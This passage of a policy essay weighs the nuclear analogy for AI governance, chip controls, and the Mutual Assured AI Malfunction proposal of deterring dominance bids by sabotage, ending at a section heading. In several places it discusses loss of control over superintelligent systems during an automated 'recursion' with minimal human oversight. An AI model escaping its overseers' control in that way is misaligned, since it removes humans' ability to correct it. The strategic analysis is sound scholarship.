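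Nuclear rules treat possession itself as dangerous. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons breaks its promise by building one, even if it never uses it. A similar rule for AI would forbid a great deal of ordinary business, because the same system that helps a chemist find a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero stress that no separate capability or setting distinguishes the two uses. They contrast this with nuclear power, where a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Nuclear technology does have a line between civilian and military use, though it is less sharp than they suggest, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for its power stations.

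A data centre could serve paying customers by day and train a military model by night with the same building, chips and staff, and a visitor would notice no difference. An enrichment plant poses a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector can measure the product. Bomb-grade uranium is enriched above 90%, far beyond what most reactors use, and routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of it, as Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The nearest measurement in a data centre is the amount of computation, which indicates the size of a training run but not its purpose.

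Possessing AI could be worse than possessing nuclear weapons in one respect, because a system that pursued its own aims might endanger its owner simply by running. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds no nuclear equivalent. Even the doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was a crude device with no will. Nuclear security means controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command, but the owners of an advanced AI would also have to control the system itself.

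### Tests and visible effects

When the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the air. Some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it and needed more evidence. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there would probably be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence. Neither side's intelligence services would be likely to know when the other had built one, and even the developers might take a while to realise they had.

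An AI laboratory can choose whether to reveal roughly what its model can do, by publishing test results or releasing the model, whereas a state could hardly develop a bomb in 1949 without setting one off. A test explosion also helped the state that carried it out by proving to its rival that the weapon worked. A government with a secret AI capability would find it harder to prove that the capability worked, because a convincing demonstration might show the rival how to defend against it.

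The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave every government the same evidence of what nuclear weapons do, at the same time, while AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI and that talk of one was drawing attention away from harms already happening. Many researchers disagree. The disagreement is itself a problem for a deterrence doctrine, because two governments that do not fear the same outcome have little reason to accept the same limits.

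Yet Hiroshima did not quickly lead to international control of nuclear weapons, and the Baruch Plan, which proposed it, failed the next year. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the nonproliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If they are right, even a terrible AI accident that frightened everybody might not lead to an agreement between the United States and China.

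### The missing second strike

A second strike is the hardest nuclear idea to apply to AI. A model could survive an attack more easily than a missile, because a copy could sit in a vault or on an ally's computers even if its country's data centres were destroyed. But the model cannot do much without chips, which are concentrated in large, fixed buildings. A second strike also requires the surviving model to inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker, and nobody has shown that a damaged AI programme could reliably do this.

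Hatz describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to punish attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That is a reasonable use of deterrence, but a state whose AI was attacked would not need to retaliate with AI. It could use missiles, cyberattacks or sanctions.

A deeper difference is that governments may be unable to say how much AI is enough. Once each superpower could destroy the other after any attack, additional warheads gave it very little extra security, so strategists could say how many it needed. One peculiarity of AI, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that its advantages do not level off. They may level off after all, but a government that cannot identify a sufficient level of AI has no obvious point at which to feel safe and stop. MAIM deals with this problem by having states respond before a rival's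 project succeeds.

### Chips and uranium

Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, has the closest counterpart in AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the comparison most fully. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich it to a low or high level. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model of lower or higher capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them.

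Strictly speaking, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because it is the machine that does the processing, and data is the material it processes. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and both tend to be conspicuous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus and the nuclear power station that supplies it, either of which an outsider could detect and monitor.

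Sastry and colleagues want to track AI chips the way governments track nuclear material, with serial numbers, export controls, inspections and remote monitoring. Chips have an advantage for this purpose because their supply chain is more concentrated. Each of the sensitive goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that the leading Taiwanese chipmaker relies on.

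One objection to the comparison is that chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them at a port as they might detect uranium, and many of the methods inspectors use for nuclear material do not work on chips. Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. They also argue that export controls encourage the excluded country to make its own. An export cartel works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make advanced chips themselves.

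More efficient training weakens the analogy further. Nuclear inspectors think in terms of breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A rough equivalent for AI is

T = C / N

where C is the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, measured in chip-days, and N is the number of chips. Suppose a model takes 10 million chip-days. A country with 100,000 chips can train it in 100 days, and a country held to 20,000 chips needs 500. If researchers then find a method that needs only a fifth of the computation, the second country can also do it in 100 days, although it has not acquired a single extra chip. Physics sets a minimum for the uranium in a bomb, and inspectors can rely on it for decades. Nobody knows the minimum computation for a capable model.

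Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on chips influence when others get a new capability more than whether they do, because they expect developers to need fewer and fewer chips to reach it. Horowitz and Kahn argue from the opposite direction but reach almost the same conclusion, conceding that export controls give the leading country some time before competitors catch up. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a delay counts as nonproliferation. A delay can be valuable to a government that has a plan for using it, but it is a much weaker foundation for a doctrine than control over a material that a rival cannot do without.

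The analogy is weakest after a model has been trained. Someone who steals a warhead design still has to obtain the uranium or plutonium. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it, gives the thief a copy that works as well as the original. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the thief avoids the step that chip controls were meant to restrict. When developers publish their weights for anyone to download, no theft is needed. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's safeguards with a little further training, and that many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download in 2024.

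Whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it on a large scale and to train its successor, and the stolen copy soon falls behind. Counting chips therefore helps a government estimate who could build the next frontier model and roughly how soon, though it is of little use for estimating who already has the last one.

### What scholars want from the analogy

Despite these mismatches, the comparison is still useful, according to Hatz, because most scholars use it to borrow concepts, such as stability, and describe exactly where AI differs, rather than to copy nuclear policy. They also learn from failures, and treat that of the Baruch Plan as a warning against any proposal that would lock in one country's lead. They see the 1940s as a precedent for discussing drastic ideas, since the physicist Niels Bohr seriously proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt,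 although both leaders rejected it.

Some of the work in the review supports this. Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. They needed to combine the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race to reach this result.

But Hatz's defence makes it difficult for the analogy to fail, because Hatz counts it as a lesson whether or not a nuclear policy suits AI. The selection of works also favours a positive verdict. Hatz left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably excluded some of its critics. Hatz is right that scholars can learn from a bad fit, but it is unclear whether officials use the comparison as carefully.

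Among critics of the nuclear comparison, McNamara warns that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition, although he also thinks the language can alert people to the danger. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. Horowitz and Kahn object that the comparison draws attention to weapons and away from prosperity, and raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms race.

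*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear precedent partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, which makes the precedent an efficient way to explain strategic stability. This is true, but critics worry that such a familiar comparison brings in assumptions nobody has checked. The Modern War Institute essay argues more convincingly that no other body of strategic thought matches nuclear deterrence theory in depth on mutual vulnerability and escalation. Strategists have good reason to read that theory, provided they check that each idea applies to AI before using it.

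### Cyber, biology and electricity

Other comparisons lead to different policies. If AI resembles cyber weapons, governments should stop trying to keep it from rivals and try to agree with them on how to use it. Klyman and Piliero cite the pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and propose a similar one on AI in influence operations. They also recommend as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly give notice of AI accidents or large training runs. Rules about conduct do not go out of date whenever the technology changes, but they are easy to break secretly. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge.

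A stolen AI model resembles a pathogen more than a nuclear weapon, because a pathogen can also be copied from a small sample, and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The comparison supports controlling dangerous work before it leaves the building. Klyman and Piliero suggest that companies assess the most capable systems in secure facilities before release, to standards like those for experiments that make a virus more dangerous. This could work well within a country, but the precedent between rivals is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

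Comparing AI to electricity leaves the least room for deterrence. Technologies with uses throughout the economy take years or decades to spread, and the scholar Jeffrey Ding, whose work the Modern War Institute essay cites, argues that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than being first to invent them. A government that believed this would invest in skills and adoption, and would not consider bombing a rival's laboratory to stop an invention that both countries would need a generation to learn to use. Unlike power stations, however, AI systems increasingly do the research that improves them. If that process accelerates, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to how long a lead takes to matter.

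Several critics of the nuclear analogy would rather regulate AI as a product. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases and audits modeled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Horowitz and Kahn propose as further models the international bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. This advice is sensible for most uses of AI, but it does not help a government that believes a rival is about to gain a lead it can never overcome, and that fear is why people keep returning to nuclear strategy.

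## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the claim that a lead would be decisive

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper responds to the danger of sabotage that Schmidt had described with Kissinger and Mundie. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that comes close to achieving it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

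The proposal is partly a prediction. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. They advise making that position safer by settling in advance what would provoke sabotage and how far it might go. Evidence that sabotage would be dangerous counts against this advice but does not show that the prediction is wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI, also treats a standoff of this kind as a possible default.

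### The five premises

The argument has five premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. A decisive lead in AI, or a loss of control over a superintelligent system, would threaten the survival of every rival state.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it.
4. Each side knows this.
5. Therefore no one dares to try.

Under the first premise, a rival has reason to fear a superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. If it lost control, the disaster might spread beyond its borders. Promises of good behavior would not reassure rivals much. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if China were in the lead, Washington would have good reason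 to threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Beijing and Moscow would have the same reason if the United States were ahead.

Of the routes to dominance, Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Human oversight would be minimal during a recursion, so the project most likely to produce a decisive lead is also the most likely to escape control.

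Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support the second and third premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by pointing to the physical infrastructure AI needs. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Critics doubt that an outsider could tell when to act or make the threat believable, but the whole argument depends first on whether a lead would be as dangerous as the first premise claims.

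### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements have little in common beyond mutual vulnerability.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Target of the threat | The attacker's population and society | The AI project |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
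| Capability required | Weapons that can survive a first strike | Knowledge of the project and a way to disable it |
| Result if deterrence fails | Destruction of both countries | Loss of the project, and perhaps a wider conflict |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with MAD is a teaching aid, and that the case for MAIM depends on features of AI. Critics object that MAIM lacks a secure second strike and that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can disable a project without first having to survive an attack, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who doesn't know which rival it will come from.

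MAIM also avoids the problem Kissinger saw in massive retaliation, because a government can damage a data centre without bringing about its own destruction. But MAIM requires a government to act on a forecast of what a rival's project will become, while nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable attack.

### Denial, punishment or preventive attack

MAIM deters mainly by denial, because sabotage makes a bid for dominance less likely to succeed. Ordinary defences do the same to an invasion, but they are used only once the invader attacks, while sabotage takes place on the rival's territory. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the phrase "preventive sabotage".

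Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the word "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison fits prevention better, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch. It is also an awkward precedent for deterrence, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 after years of threats had failed to end the programme. Deterrence of the kind MAIM proposes would have worked only if Iran had given up the programme before the strikes.

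In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether denial would be enough to deter a state. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses essentially the same thing whether it halts its project or has it sabotaged. If so, it has little to lose by going ahead.

A variant of the deterrence inequality shows how serious this is. Let V be the value of dominance, K the cost of the project, s the chance that sabotage succeeds, and D any further damage that rivals inflict. A state gains by trying if

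(1 − s) × V > K + s × D

Suppose dominance is worth 100 and the project costs 10. If rivals do nothing beyond disabling the project, it is worth attempting unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of success. If they also inflict further damage of 30, a 70% chance is enough to deter. The more dominance is worth, the closer to certain the sabotage has to be. A decisive lead would therefore give rivals a strong reason to attack and the leader a strong reason to take the risk.

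Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to press on. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but in making it they give up the claim that MAIM would deter every government from trying.

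In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), RAND's Philip Root models the rivalry between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the most economic growth in this model, yet both countries choose sabotage. The result supports the prediction by Hendrycks and his co-authors that states will be willing to sabotage each other. It gives less support to their policy, because they hope this willingness will make actual sabotage unnecessary, whereas both sides carry it out in Root's basic game.

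In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr regards such threats as threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. Both descriptions can be accurate, since governments that launch preventive attacks nearly always regard them as self-defence. Whether the threat makes war less likely is a separate dispute.

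### The ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to have an escalation ladder, so that a government alarmed by a rival's project has choices other than doing nothing or going to war. The ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attacks on data centres to threats unrelated to AI. A state would start low and escalate only if the rival ignored it.

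"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes four measures to keep the standoff stable. One is for rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. Another is for developers to build large data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

The third measure is for states not to fortify their AI projects against each other. A state that suddenly began to protect its data centres from attack would appear to be preparing a bid for dominance, and its rivals might strike before the work was finished. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences for similar reasons. Finally, inspections, perhaps partly carried out by AI, would let each side confirm what the other was building. Agreed verification could then gradually replace espionage and sabotage.

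Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. The third is competitiveness, which means that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces while reducing their dependence on chips from Taiwan.

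Nonproliferation is in tension with the rule against fortification. A laboratory has to guard its weights well to keep them from criminals, but stronger network security also makes it harder for a rival state to use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. A data centre that keeps out thieves can still be exposed to a superpower's missiles, but then the rival has only the most dangerous rungs left.

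*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a deterrence regime would probably be temporary, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. As training becomes cheaper, a dangerous project could fit in a smaller building, which rivals might never notice. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

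### Could a few months' lead decide the outcome?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose criticisms Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two countries are probably only months apart. American firms have far more compute than Chinese ones, but their lead in models is smaller than this suggests. A joint congressional investigation, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform close to the frontier. It attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

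A lead is hard to make decisive if rivals can copy it. But developers can extract capabilities only from a model they can access, and a government that expected its next system to give it a decisive lead would be unlikely to sell access to it. Its rivals would then have to steal the model or build their own.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, by which they mean fully autonomous AI research, could turn a short lead into a huge one. They also note that leading companies are planning for a recursion. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, but people still direct the work, so it is not yet a recursion in this sense.

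Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival when it starts a recursion that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader has made as much progress as five years would have brought at the old pace, and the difference in capability is enormous. But if the rival then starts its own recursion and moves just as fast, it is still only six months behind and will reach the leader's current capability in half a year. The lead is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible in the meantime, such as disarming the rival or crippling its AI programme.

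### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to any such attempt. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that wealth and technology give a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times the economic strength of North Korea. Neither advantage has enabled the United States to dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital.

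For a lead in AI to be decisive, it would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could try to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut its leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever missiles survived. The last two methods could make up for some failures in the first.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that AI could expose them. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find even a stationary submarine as far down as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Pimpale expects AI to make these satellites and drones much cheaper to design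 and build.

Winter-Levy is doubtful, mainly because of physics. Searchers have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Drones have limited endurance, and a defender can confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. The US Navy did become good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, helped by noisy Soviet designs and the narrow passages the boats had to use. Submarines can therefore become vulnerable for a time, although Winter-Levy says the Soviet boats were never vulnerable enough in that period for a disarming strike.

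Wohlstetter multiplied probabilities to show how fragile a retaliatory force could be, but the same method now shows how hard it would be for an attacker to destroy one entirely. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, it will sink all ten only about 60% of the time, assuming that the chances are independent. Even at 99% each, at least one submarine escapes in about one attempt out of ten, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation against the real targets, so it would not know its odds of success.

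Mobile launchers, the missile trucks that Russia and China partly rely on, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting through such material. An attacker can bombard the area where a launcher is likely to be without knowing its exact position, and AI could make that area much smaller. Still, the defender can respond cheaply and without advanced AI by putting nets over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

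The defender can use AI too. In his Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman, one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, expects AI to improve deception as well as detection. A defender might insert false images into a rival's satellite feed or send out drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. He concludes that any advantage may be brief and hard to measure. That would leave both sides less sure of the nuclear balance, which might encourage them to build more weapons but might also make a first strike look too risky.

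### Missile defence and command networks

Pimpale's argument about missile defence rests mostly on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to neutralise each additional weapon the other side builds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race, as Kent found in the 1960s. A state with a large lead in AI could automate design, testing and paperwork to cut its own costs while its rival's stayed the same. Pimpale writes that if interceptors cost $100,000 each, it would make sense to keep building them. The United States could then put tens of thousands of them in orbit.

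Pimpale's illustrative example requires the cost of the interceptor to fall a hundredfold. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Even a tenfold cut looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's own evidence. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two launch companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. Production costs would also have to fall by 70% to 80% to reach a tenfold cut. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could, since the price of many components largely reflects earlier research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only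 a few thousand. A rich country might also accept an even cost ratio and outspend its rival.

Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences.

Nuclear command networks may be the weakest point, since AI is already good at finding flaws in software. The American system has more than 150 components, and some must have vulnerabilities. But nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership was killed. A cyberattack is therefore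 more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay could give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers.

### How sure would an attacker need to be?

In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer treatment of the subject, a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Most academic strategists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable damage, so destroying the other nine-tenths would be pointless. American policy has long followed a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A Chinese planner who knows this has reason to worry about improvements in American targeting, even if they fall well short of perfection.

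Timing matters as much as certainty. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces military advantages with how fast the threatened state can adapt. Satellites and interceptors take years to build and are deployed in plain view, but a better method of analysing existing intelligence could arrive suddenly and in secret. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state without a comparable AI industry only temporarily, because the state will eventually be unable to improve its defences fast enough.

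These positions are closer than they seem. A six-month lead in AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a major nuclear power, because most of the necessary equipment would not exist yet. A lead that kept growing for a decade or more plausibly could. Because this danger develops slowly, the weaker state has more choices than MAIM suggests. It can build more submarines and decoys, and watch for the satellites and interceptors that an attack would require. Pimpale thinks such measures would work only for a while, since the leader could defeat each new weapon for less than the weapon cost. He also warns that interference with the leader's AI programme has to come before the leader has trained the systems that matter.

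This argument does not refute two parts of the first premise. The first is that superintelligence might produce a weapon nobody has thought of. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that advanced AI could suddenly yield a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. The victim would still have its nuclear weapons, but governments may not want to bet their survival on having foreseen every possibility. The second part is loss of control, since the submarines that deter governments cannot deter an AI system that no government controls. The case for MAIM therefore depends more on the danger of losing control than its comparison with MAD suggests.

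### The case for trying to win

The most direct alternative to MAIM is for a state to seek the lead and keep it. This was the aim of the AI Manhattan Project that a congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put first among the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report. According to MeriTalk, the project's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across all kinds of thinking. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project high priority.

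The proposal surprised specialists. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a Hyperdimensional commentary from that week, describes AI policy researchers' phones all lighting up at once. But the proposal suited the mood in Washington, where Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has continued to follow the subject, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the AI industry as well as undersea competition.

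The case for such a programme is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. If a lead in AI is decisive, the country that comes second may lose its independence, so a country cannot safely hold back unless it is sure its rival is doing the same. Even if a lead is not decisive, the winner gains a stronger economy and better armed forces, so a country should try to lead in either case. A comfortable lead might also make AI safer, because the leading developer could spend time on testing without falling behind.

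Supporters can also point to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this restraint to moral and political limits that might also apply to AI. Schmidt himself said in 2021 that the United States would want to get there first.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that it assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of annihilation, without acting to prevent it. The original Manhattan Project took place in secret during a war, whereas the whole world could see an enormous new data centre and guess its purpose. China would then have strong reason to interfere. The argument for leading in either case overlooks this because it treats the rival's behavior as fixed. It is also just as persuasive in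 Beijing, and if both governments follow it, they will race towards a recursion that neither may be able to control.

The nuclear precedent gives only partial support to this reply. The Soviet Union refused to accept the American monopoly, but it responded by spying on the American programme and building its own bomb. Neither state attacked the other's laboratories. Great powers have usually preferred catching up to sabotage when they thought they could catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors need a reason to expect something different this time, and the recursion provides one, since a state that expected to fall hopelessly behind within months could not count on having four years to catch up, as the Soviet Union did.

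Their reply is most convincing against an open, government-run bid for a monopoly, and less so against the more ordinary ambition to stay ahead. They share that ambition, since competitiveness is one of their three aims. The same chips, data centres and researchers serve both purposes, so even if a government wanted only a healthy lead, its rival would have to judge its intentions from outside.

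## Whether rivals could detect a project, set red lines and make the threat believed

MAIM can deter a government only if its rivals can notice a bid for dominance in time, recognise when it has gone too far, and stop it. The government must also believe that they would. Critics have challenged each of these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja answered many of the objections in September 2025, but some of the best evidence on detection is more recent.

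### What a rival can observe

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that in commercial satellite images with half-metre pixels, analysts can pick out the main halls, usually the largest buildings in the area, along with rows of backup generators and the big round fans of cooling towers. A building of similar size with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. Analysts can also compare images over time to see how fast construction is moving. At the two sites in the study, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

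Analysts can use such images to estimate computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI has a public directory of data centres. Its entry *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and human spies, so they can presumably make more accurate estimates. As MAIM assumes, a state would struggle to build a very large data centre without its rivals noticing.

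It is much harder to find out what goes on inside a data centre. The chips are indoors, so images do not reveal their number or type. Epoch AI infers these partly from company disclosures and information about chip supply, but a government could suppress or falsify the disclosures. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary buildings. An analyst also cannot tell from a photograph of the roof whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model.

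Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and none of them needs a new building. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted that it had surprised them. DeepSeek was catching up rather than bidding for dominance, and the company made R1 public itself. A similar advance at a laboratory that already had the most compute would be more dangerous, and the laboratory could keep it secret.

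Leading laboratories already keep their best models to themselves for a time. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought laboratories would keep models capable of speeding up AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Those who expected models to stay internal pointed out that releasing one would help competitors and use up chips the laboratory needed for its own research. Others thought companies would need the revenue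 too much to hold a model back.

A foreign government that tests only public models is therefore measuring capabilities that developers have already surpassed internally. It may also misread why companies keep models secret. Many of the employees in Mills's report want to keep models internal because they doubt that anyone can release them safely. An analyst in Beijing cannot tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous or using it to build the next one.

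But the secrecy is far from complete, since more than two dozen people discussed it with a reporter. Arnold considers security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese ones are much harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. China may therefore know more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones. This would help MAIM somewhat as long as the United States is ahead, because the country with more reason to be alarmed would also be better informed. However, a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, and the rival cannot know which the spy came for.

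Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely. They attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, and argue that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to be more open. Arnold accepts that MAIM could work if states tracked more kinds of evidence and set clear thresholds for action. Even without MAIM, governments would spy on each other's laboratories and worry about what they found. But a government that only watches can correct a mistaken estimate later, and the correction does little good if the government has already attacked a data centre.

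### How often a warning would be right

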